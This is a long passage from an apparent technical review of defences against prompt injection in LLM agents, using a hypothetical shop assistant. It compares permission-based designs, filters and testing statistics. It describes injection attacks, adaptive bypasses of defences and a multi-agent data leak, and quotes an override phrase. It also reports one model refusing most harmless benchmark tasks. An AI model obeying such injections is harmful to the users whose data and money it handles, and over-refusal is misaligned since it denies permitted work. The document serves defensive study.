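Most evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings, where attackers plant injections in the data that tools return. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do everything through a command line. Each pair of figures in the table gives the undefended agent first and the protected agent second.

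| Evaluation | Model and benchmark | Design | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | FIDES | 152 → 0 attacks | 84% → 50% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, ASB | Progent | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open models, AgentDojo | Progent | 16.7% → 4.9% | 59% → 44% |
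| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open models, AgentDojo | CaMeL | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59% → 25% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1, multi-agent AgentDojo | CaMeL | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78% → 38% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, multi-agent AgentDojo | CaMeL | 1.5% → 0% | 69% → 54% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5, multi-agent AgentDojo | CaMeL | 0% → 0% | 87% → 73% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, INFUSE | CaMeL-style limits | 46.5% → 43.0% | 54% → 32% |
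| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, INFUSE | Progent, adapted | 46.5% → 43.0% | 54% → 17% |

The INFUSE rows count tasks completed during attacks, while the other rows count tasks completed when there was no attack. The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Of the other 45, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with it.

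On AgentDojo, CaMeL stops more attacks than Progent, but the agent completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) also found this when it ran adapted versions of both on the same tests. With Progent, 24 of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 tasks.

CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller drop in performance. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The choice of model probably explains much of the difference between the studies, since the model has to write a working program before it sees any data. One of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested wrote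 programs that failed to run in 68% of attempts.

Xu and colleagues conclude from their results that a model's mistakes let attacks through when it writes the permissions, but cause tasks to fail when it writes the program. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem with permissions. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models also followed injections more often. CapLite therefore derives its rules from the tools' definitions. It permits a change or a message only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other details that determine whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks.

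For the strongest models, the case for these designs depends on attacks that the usual benchmarks don't include. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 percentage points in a test where no attack had succeeded without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work, as some did when Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), every attack from an existing set failed against an undefended recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced that rate to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks.

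There is less evidence on how well the designs themselves resist adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent did no better, at 2.6%. But they used only one hand-written template, and attackers with more time might find a better one.

INFUSE gives the least encouraging results. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear reduction in attack success for any of five models, and with Progent the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. They limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, which had to evaluate free-form shell commands. Rules for such commands are harder to write than a rule that permits "send_email" to one address, because a single command can read a file, change it and send it somewhere. The scoring may also have hidden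 some of the benefit, because their judge could count an agent as compromised for starting to follow an injection, even if the limits blocked the attack.

The designs can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured the cost of 17 tasks in which agents operated a desktop computer, with up to five attempts at each. The total was $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES. The shop's assistant handles a few kinds of request, so its developer may not need a general planner. Ordinary code could choose the action from the quarantined model's typed answer.

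### How certain the limits are

OpenAI calls Lockdown Mode deterministic. That is fair for the requests it blocks, but the mode doesn't guarantee what the model will answer or which of the still-permitted actions the model will take.

Suppose the shop's assistant can reply only to the sender and read only that sender's orders. A customer forwards a document containing an instruction that someone else hid there, and the assistant tells the customer that the deadline for returns has passed. The customer loses money even though the permissions all worked. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only an agent's text. CapLite's guarantee doesn't cover these attacks either. When Xu and colleagues calculated their attack success rate, they excluded a test in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the final answer.

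An attacker can also misuse a permitted action. A dishonest customer might use an injection to get a refund on an order that arrived safely. The order, amount and payment card would all be correct, so rules about those details wouldn't stop it. But if the code allows at most 20 automatic refunds a day of up to $50 each, the shop can lose no more than $1,000 a day this way, however well the injection works.

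Permitted actions can go wrong even without an attacker. In one of the AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues examined, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. The agent, running under FIDES, judged a payment suspicious from its size alone, without reading its description, and changed the password. This broke no FIDES rule because the agent had used only trusted data.

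The rules may be wrong. To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack used. A developer can't know which fields future attacks will use and could easily miss one, such as the delivery note on an old order. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a forgotten label can let an attack through. A developer who builds a similar system should make "untrusted" the default.

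Labels can also disappear when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents on GPT-5.2 and protected each with CaMeL. A user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read the details from a database that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

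One remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing tool output. This stopped every attack tested, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66% of tasks, compared with 73% when CaMeL was applied to each agent individually. The protection also depends on the interpreter correctly tracking which data is untrusted, which CaMeL's doesn't always do. For example, if a program sets a value only when some untrusted text meets a condition, the interpreter can leave the value marked as trusted even though it depends on that text.

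## Adding filters and instructions that try to recognise the attack

Permissions can't stop the assistant from telling a customer the wrong returns deadline. Preventing that kind of harm requires judging a text's content. The shop can filter incoming emails for attacks, check replies with another filter, or instruct the model to ignore commands in the text it reads.

Many developers try these measures first. The shop could change its system prompt in minutes and connect a ready-made classifier within hours, and the assistant would keep all its tools. By comparison, limiting lookups to the sender's own orders takes days, and designs such as CaMeL prevent agents from completing some tasks.

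### How each measure decides

A pattern rule looks for particular text. Developers can write such rules in YARA, a malware identification tool. YARA rules use logical conditions to combine words, byte sequences and regular expressions (templates that match many similar strings). A rule might flag any email that contains both a phrase from a published attack and the name of one of the assistant's tools. Such a rule runs almost instantly and staff can see why it fired, but an attacker may get past it by rewording the phrase.

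A perplexity filter measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Strings of random-looking tokens, like those Geiping and colleagues' optimiser produced, score far higher than ordinary prose. Harmless text such as part numbers can also score high, and an injection in fluent English scores low. Optimised strings work less well on newer models, so there are now fewer effective attacks of this kind for the filter to catch.

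A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each input, and the application blocks any input that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested several small models on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries. At the default threshold, a model with 0.8 billion parameters missed 89% of the attacks. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of the harmless queries, three of the five larger models caught 96% to 99% of the attacks. One per cent of 150 is one or two queries, so a developer can't set a threshold precisely from a test that small.

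A judge is a general-purpose language model that the developer prompts to look for attacks. It needs no training and can take the application's task into account, but it costs more to run than a small classifier.

Unlike filters, added instructions rely on the model under attack to recognise the attack. The developer can remind the model not to follow commands in the data, repeat the user's task after the data (a "sandwich"), or use delimiters to mark where the data begins and ends.

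### How well judges and classifiers work

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results for a judge. Whenever a tool returned data to an agent, a second model checked the data for an injected prompt and copied out any it found. Code then searched the data for the same words in the same order, ignoring spacing and punctuation, and deleted the match. The agent continued with the remaining text.

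The test used AgentDojo's 629 attack scenarios, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. Each attack was tried in four versions and counted as a success if any of them worked.

| Defence | Clean data flagged | Injected data missed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 54.5% |
| Delimiters | n/a | n/a | 51.5% |
| Repeating the user's task | n/a | n/a | 29.9% |
| DeBERTa, a small trained classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
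| GPT-3.5 as judge | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 almost always recognised injections when it acted as the judge, even though it often followed them as the agent. *BrowseSafe++*, by Chen and colleagues, found the same gap in a test of 15 models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection on a web page, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in a separate test. A second call to the application's own model can therefore catch attacks that the model would follow in the first call.

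The judge has to be capable enough, though. The smallest model that Shi, Zhu and colleagues tried, Qwen3-0.6B, flagged 63% of clean data. With its reasoning mode on, it missed 76% of the injections instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors in either mode.

AgentDojo is also an easy test for a judge, because its attacks use stock phrases such as "ignore the previous instructions". Real web pages are harder because they contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. On the pages that Chen and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of 16 prompted models overall, but it flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of them but missed roughly a fifth of the attacks.

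Chen and colleagues did better with a 0.8-billion-parameter classifier. They trained it on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection, so it couldn't rely on a page's topic or style. It flagged 1.4% of harmless pages in HTML and 7.4% in Markdown, a simpler text format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

But the training and test pages came from the same collection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that trained classifiers have reported false-alarm rates below 1% on their own test sets because those sets resemble the training data. The shop's emails would differ from the pages used to train this classifier, and nearly all of them ask for something. A filter that treats any request as suspicious would be useless there, so the shop needs to test the classifier on its own emails.

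A low false-alarm rate also doesn't show that a filter reliably catches attacks. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the classifier PromptGuard flagged only 0.6% of harmless prompts, but it caught only about 53% of the jailbreaks aimed at two of the three models tested.

If a filter gives no clear answer about an email, the shop should send that email to staff. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, one guardrail's answers were sometimes cut off before the verdict. The software treated those inputs as harmless, and the detection rate fell to 55%.

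### Instructions added to the prompt

A system prompt can greatly change a model's ordinary behaviour, but it's less reliable when an attacker writes competing instructions. When Aljumaily and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 of 144 attacks succeeded without an added warning and 18 of 144 succeeded with one.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a benchmark of agents that call tools, adding a reminder raised the attack success rate on all four, for example from 29.6% to 42.2% on Llama 3. Repeating the user's task lowered the rate on all four, to between 3.3% and 21.4%. A developer therefore can't assume that a sensible-sounding warning is harmless.

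Larger models may fail in a different way. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents were about an Edifier product, and one of those four contained a hidden instruction to recommend it. The instruction raised the share of trials in which GPT-4o mini put the product in its top two from 17% to 40%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 recommended the product less often with the instruction than without it. Paeng then tried seven additions to the prompt, with 50 trials for each model and condition.

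| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 54% | 26% |
| Injection, nothing added | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Specific warning about injections | 20% | 6% |
| Specific warning and a list of objective criteria | 34% | 6% |
| Objective criteria alone | 36% | 22% |
| Examples of clean and injected documents | 0% | 2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6% | 0% |
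| Reasoning with a verdict on each document | 4% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the product reached the top two, and so whether an added instruction restored the recommendations the model would have made without the injection. None of the seven instructions fully did. The percentages don't measure attack success, because both Claude models had already resisted the attacker's aim. The most useful instruction listed what to compare, such as battery life and price, and didn't mention injections. When Opus had to give a verdict on each document, it identified the injection every time. In 96% of those trials it also wrote that it would judge the products on their merits, yet it rarely recommended the Edifier.

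With only fifty trials, small differences could be due to chance. Sonnet's 22% with objective criteria and 26% without an injection are 11 and 13 recommendations, so the criteria may have fully restored its normal behaviour. The test also covered only one type of product and one language, Korean. But the drop on Opus from 54% to 8% is too large to be chance, and it suggests a new kind of attack. If the shop's assistant recommended products based on reviews, a competitor could make it recommend a product less often by planting a clumsy injection in one of that product's reviews.

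### What injection defences cost in fidelity

Paeng's results suggest a drawback that attack success rates don't measure. A model can avoid obeying an injection by treating it as ordinary data or by ignoring that part of the text, and both count as a successful defence. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes the two.

In one example, the task is to list every university in a document, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" into the document. A model that obeys the insertion answers "California". One that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The test has 1,168 examples of counting, extraction, translation and editing. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of examples in which the model doesn't answer the inserted question,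 and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore the insertion.

None of the 48 tested configurations scored highly on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B had 47.8% security and 96.5% fidelity. Training it with a defence called SecAlign raised its security to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity to 71.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, while GPT-5.4 Mini had 61.6% security and 89.9% fidelity. In a separate test with 252 tool-using scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 all had perfect security, but their fidelity ranged from 53% to 73%.

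The inserted questions were fixed in advance, so the security figures may overstate protection against a determined attacker. Hermon and colleagues also tested defences built into models, not separate filters, but a filter that deletes suspicious passages can cause the same loss. A customer might write, "Ignore my last email and send it to my office instead." If the filter deletes that sentence as an injection, the parcel goes to the wrong address and nobody sees an error.

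### DefensiveTokens

Chen, Wang and colleagues designed DefensiveTokens to protect applications better than a written instruction does, without changing the model's weights. The provider trains five new tokens and supplies them with the model. Developers can put these tokens before the input for protection, or omit them to keep the model's original behaviour.

Each token is a vector of numbers with no corresponding word. To train the five vectors, t, the provider minimises

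−log p(y | t, x),

where x is an input and y is the answer the model should give. Half the training inputs are ordinary and half contain an injection. The target answers are ones the undefended model gave to the clean inputs, which helps preserve its usual style. Training adjusts about 20,000 numbers and took one hour on four A100 processors. The trained vectors are about a hundred times larger than those of ordinary words, which may be why no written warning has the same effect.

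On a benchmark of 31,000 injections, the tokens reduced average attack success across four open models to 0.24%. Retraining the weights reduced it to between 0.20% and 0.51%, and the written defences left it above 11%. Optimised attacks by someone who knew the tokens' values still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. The tokens aren't designed to stop jailbreaks.

Chen, Wang and colleagues reported little loss in answer quality, but Hermon and colleagues found a large loss of fidelity. With the tokens switched on, the share of examples in which two models ignored the inserted text rose by an average of 42 percentage points. Both findings can be true because a fluent answer can still omit something. The tokens therefore suit an assistant that classifies emails better than one that translates them.

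Like Arif and colleagues' learned prefix, DefensiveTokens cannot be used through a text-only API. The shop could use them only if its provider trained them and offered a way to switch them on. A developer running an open model could train the tokens itself.

### Rapid-release filtering

A filter that is trained only once becomes less effective as attacks change. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) notes that the decline can be substantial. Security companies therefore update filters for language models much as they update antivirus software.

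*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's process. Every night, software collects new research papers and security reports and ranks the threats in them. An analyst reviews the most important threats and writes a YARA rule for any attack that has a recognisable form. Cisco tests the rule on normal prompts, then releases it as immediate protection. Meanwhile, other software applies the new attack technique to many harmful requests to produce training examples for a classifier. Before customers rely on the new classifier, Cisco runs it alongside the old one, and can switch back if something goes wrong.

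*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study, measured how fast such a cycle can run. It describes a filter with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor uses in its product. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless texts with a similar form or topic. The system keeps every example that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some easier ones, and trains a new version on these and the examples from earlier rounds. It then checks the new version's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The system releases the new version automatically only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

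A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over. Some updates also reduced false alarms. The original filter flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests, and the updated one flagged under 2%.

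Updating the filter for one attack may do little against the next. The original filter scored 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. After five updates for other threats it scored 69, and the sixth, which targeted this attack, raised the score to 97. Attackers can use a new technique freely until someone notices it, and the reported hours don't include that time. The test sets for the new threats came mostly from Sangfor's own traffic, and the study doesn't report how attackers responded to each update.

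The shop couldn't run such a process itself, but it could buy a filter from a company that does. It should ask how quickly the company responds to attacks that customers report, since an injection written for one shop's assistant may never appear in a research paper. Even a large provider may take longer than Sangfor, as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5.

### Vassilev's theorem on finite guardrails

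Some people cite a mathematical proof as the reason for these endless updates. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, said in its announcement that the proof shows no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

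The theorem concerns a policy that forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because prompts can have any length and anyone can lengthen a forbidden one by adding harmless words. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can never verify.

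The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number.

1. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
2. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker verifies the statement.
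3. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n.
4. If the program ever output an x, a program shorter than n would have produced it, and the verified statement would be false. The checker therefore never verifies the statement for any x.

The theorem is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. A filter that rejected every email would let no attack through, even though it couldn't prove the statement either. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompt will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the proof alone. It would need a further argument that a filter which lets useful prompts through must also let some harmful ones through. That is plausible, given how many ways a request can be phrased.

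Vassilev gives a second version for models with a maximum prompt length. These models can receive only finitely many prompts, so a complete list of correct verdicts could exist in principle, but it would be impossibly large.

The paper's definitions extend the theorem to controls outside the model, contrary to the common claim that it covers only safeguards inside. They include application guardrails, which run alongside the model and may "restrict how AI tools function within specific workflows", as well as approval steps and safety interlocks. The shop's rule about who can receive an email is a guardrail by that definition.

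But the theorem doesn't imply that a prompt can defeat every such control. Vassilev limits the results to systems with information that must not be extracted through prompts, and the proof concerns checkers that verify statements about those prompts. If the shop deletes the refund function and revokes its credential, no email can make the assistant issue a refund, and the control doesn't have to classify the email. Whether a prompt can defeat a control depends on whether the control relies on interpreting language, not on whether it sits inside or outside the model.

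Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes a similar distinction for gatekeepers that decide whether an AI-written program may run. The paper proves that no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program while rejecting every unsafe one. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, and do something forbidden if it finds one. Nobody can certify that program as safe without proving the conjecture. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. It can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The shop can easily write such a list because its assistant needs only a few kinds of action.

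NIST recommends searching for new attacks before others find them, updating guardrails continuously, and limiting the damage when a guardrail fails. This advice is sound regardless of what the theorem proves.

### Filters as a second layer

Published filters have often failed against adaptive attacks, and Swanda and colleagues say attackers can bypass every current detection system under some conditions. The shop therefore shouldn't give its assistant a dangerous permission in the belief that a filter will catch any misuse.

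Filters are still worth adding once the permissions are in place, because they can catch false statements in replies and misuse of permitted actions, which permissions don't prevent. They matter even more for an application whose main risk is jailbreaks. An output filter can also check what the model wrote, however the attacker disguised the request.

A filter can also give staff time to respond. Suppose an injection works on the model 2% of the time and a filter catches 90% of attempts. If these rates were independent, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 18% of the time, instead of 87% without the filter. A real attacker learns from failures, so the benefit would probably be smaller. But about 90 of those attempts would trigger an alert, and provided someone reads the alerts, staff could block the sender or switch off refunds long before the hundredth attempt.

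Permissions also let the shop use a less aggressive filter. Hermon and colleagues compare the expected costs of keeping and removing a suspicious passage. If the probability that it is an attack is α, keeping it costs α × C_sec on average, where C_sec is the cost of a successful attack. Removing it costs (1 − α) × C_fid, where C_fid is the cost of losing a legitimate passage. Removal is therefore cheaper when

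α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

Suppose each email the filter wrongly stops costs the shop $5 in staff time. If a successful attack could expose the whole customer database and cost $50,000, the shop should stop any email with more than about a 0.01% chance of being an attack, and staff would have to read almost every email. If permissions limit the loss to one $50 refund, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the assistant can answer most customers itself.

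## Testing what the constraint stops and what it costs

Many of the shop's figures so far, such as an injection that works 2% of the time, have been guesses. The shop can replace them with measurements before it relies on a constraint. This section uses the example of the rule that lets the assistant look up only the verified sender's own orders. The shop wants this rule to prevent emails from making the assistant pass one customer's details to somebody else.

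### The test plan

The tests run on a copy of the application with invented customers, like the one used to reproduce an attack, except that its mail server stores outgoing messages for inspection. The tests need four sets of emails.

| Test set | Where it comes from | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| The observed attack | The logs, exactly as it arrived | Whether the rule stops the attack that prompted it |
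| Variants | New wordings, and the same instruction moved to an attachment or a tracking page | Whether the rule stops the whole class of attack |
| Informed attacks | People and software that have read the rule's code | Whether there is a way round it |
| Ordinary emails | A random sample of real ones, with personal details replaced | What customers lose |

Each set runs twice, with the rule and without it, because a model that would resist an attack anyway makes any safeguard look effective. When Anthropic ran this kind of comparison on its browser agent, attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each figure came from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could be due to chance. Without the 8.0% figure, Anthropic might have credited the old safeguards with stopping 92% of attacks.

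The informed testers are the most expensive part of the plan and the hardest to do without. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but most now failed more than 90% of the time. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls both times. An automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human testers collectively succeeded every time, but the shop should use both methods.

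All 12 defences relied on prompts, training or detection, so these results are weak evidence about permissions. Narisetty and colleagues describe a protocol for testing limits on actions. The attacker knows the policy, forges the labels that mark data as trusted, and tries to persuade the person who approves requests. At the shop, a tester who knows the policy would start by forging a customer's email address.

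Both runs must use the model version, settings and prompts that customers will get, which can be hard to ensure. In September 2026, Anthropic reported tests of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent in which the older Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, because a classifier had passed requests to it. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled. The same report corrected earlier results labelled "without thinking", because a new default in the API had switched the models' reasoning on.

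The shop should therefore set every option explicitly and check its log of which model answered. Providers often update closed models without announcing it (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*), so the shop should also alternate runs with and without the rule so that an update affects both halves of the comparison.

### Checking the code and measuring the harm

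Whether the code enforces the rule is a separate question from how often customers' details still reach the wrong person.

To answer the first question, the shop can replace the model with a short program that makes the calls an attacker would want, such as a lookup with another customer's number, with no number, or with a token left over from an earlier email. The database should refuse them all. The test involves no random sampling of text, so the shop doesn't need to repeat it hundreds of times, and a single failure is a bug. Someone should also read the database account's permissions, because the program only makes the calls its author thought of.

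Personal details can still leak when the code works perfectly. A gift order contains the recipient's address as well as the buyer's. A staff note on one order may mention another customer. If the mail server accepts a forged address, the code will give the attacker the victim's orders. Only trials of the whole application can show how often these leaks happen.

In each trial, the shop should record whether the model requested another customer's order, whether the database refused, and whether anyone's details left the system. Suppose with the rule on, the model makes a forbidden request in 58 of 200 trials, about as often as before, and the database refuses every time. The rule prevented those 58 requests from leaking another customer's details. If the model had made no forbidden requests, something else must have changed, and the trials would not have tested the rule.

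### What 0 out of 200 means

The shop freezes a set of 200 different attack emails, made up of the observed attack, variants of it and the informed testers' final versions. Without the rule, 60 of them (30%) succeed, though with this sample size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 37%. With the rule, none succeeds. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but the true rate with the rule may still be above zero.

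Call the true rate p. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

When none of 200 trials succeeds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the true success rate of 3/200, or 1.5%. If the true rate were higher, 200 trials would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. One success would raise the upper bound to about 2.4%.

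An attacker can keep sending emails. If each attempt independently has a 1.5% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22%, so at least one succeeds about 78% of the time. The shop's perfect score does not rule out this risk.

To bound the rate at 0.1%, the shop would need 3/0.001 = 3,000 trials without a success. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 10%.

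Published tests vary widely in what they could detect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked replies before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, which by the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate. *AttackEval* (2026) has only 25 prompts in each category, so a category with no successful attacks would have an upper bound of about 12% on its success rate. It calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the observed results, which in that case would give a misleading interval of 0% to 0%.

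### When attempts aren't independent

The 200 emails need to differ substantially from one another. If the shop had run 20 wordings ten times each, and each wording either nearly always worked or nearly always failed, it would in effect have tested only 20 attacks, and the upper bound would be about 15%. For the same reason, running each of the 200 emails 15 times would not amount to testing 3,000 attacks.

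Attempts in a real attack may not be independent either. Several reports give success rates by number of attempts, which can be compared with the rates that independent attempts would produce. The figures below come from Anthropic for Opus 5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
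|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

The calculation works fairly well for 10 or 15 attempts but badly for 100 or more, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others and repeated attempts on the hard ones usually fail. Anthropic saw an extreme case in July 2026, when an attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks in which Opus 5 operated a computer. Only 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all on one task, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on about nine of the 14 tasks.

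The average attack success rate can therefore be low even when attacks through one route usually succeed. The shop should break its results down by entry point and type of request, and treat even a few successful attacks in one group as a vulnerability to investigate.

If attackers learn as they go, assuming a constant chance of success per attempt makes the estimate too low. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon against a swarm of up to 16 agents that shared notes. Based on the results after 150 attempts, a constant chance per attempt would have led to successful attacks in about 26% of scenarios within 320 attempts, but the actual figure was 34%. In another test, the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the swarm in 35% of scenarios when the swarm had no stored techniques, but in only 5% when the swarm could save successful techniques and reuse them in later scenarios.

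The informed testers at the shop learn the same way, so the rule of three doesn't apply to their search. The shop should report the search separately, as the number of attempts the testers made and the hours they spent before they succeeded or gave up.

### Why another test would give another number

The 1.5% bound applies to new attacks drawn from the same mix as the 200 tested. It can't cover techniques not yet invented, because the sample contains none. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". Three choices by the tester strongly affect the result.

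The first is the set of attacks and tasks. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it used a graphical interface. Between Anthropic's July and September reports, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks to its benchmark, and the later tests also let an older model answer some requests.

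Figures from different tests are even harder to compare. VentureBeat warned against comparing a published robustness score of 0.963 with the 31.5% of attempts that succeeded against an Anthropic browser agent. The score came from known attacks on one kind of system, while the 31.5% came from an attacker that adapted to the model across 129 browser environments.

The second choice is how to grade a trial. *AttackEval* counts an attack as successful if it gets past the filter, whether or not the model obeys it. *OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave multiple-choice questions a fifth option containing an instruction, and counted a success whenever a correct answer became wrong, even if the model didn't choose the added option. Kurakin and colleagues required a nearly exact tool call, but the call could be harmless. By these standards, the 58 forbidden requests that the shop's database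 refused might all have counted as successful attacks.

Many tests use a language model as the grader. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. The grader may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and an attack that fools the application may fool the grader too. A defence that uses a similar model as a filter will also look better than it is, because the filter and the grader miss the same attacks.

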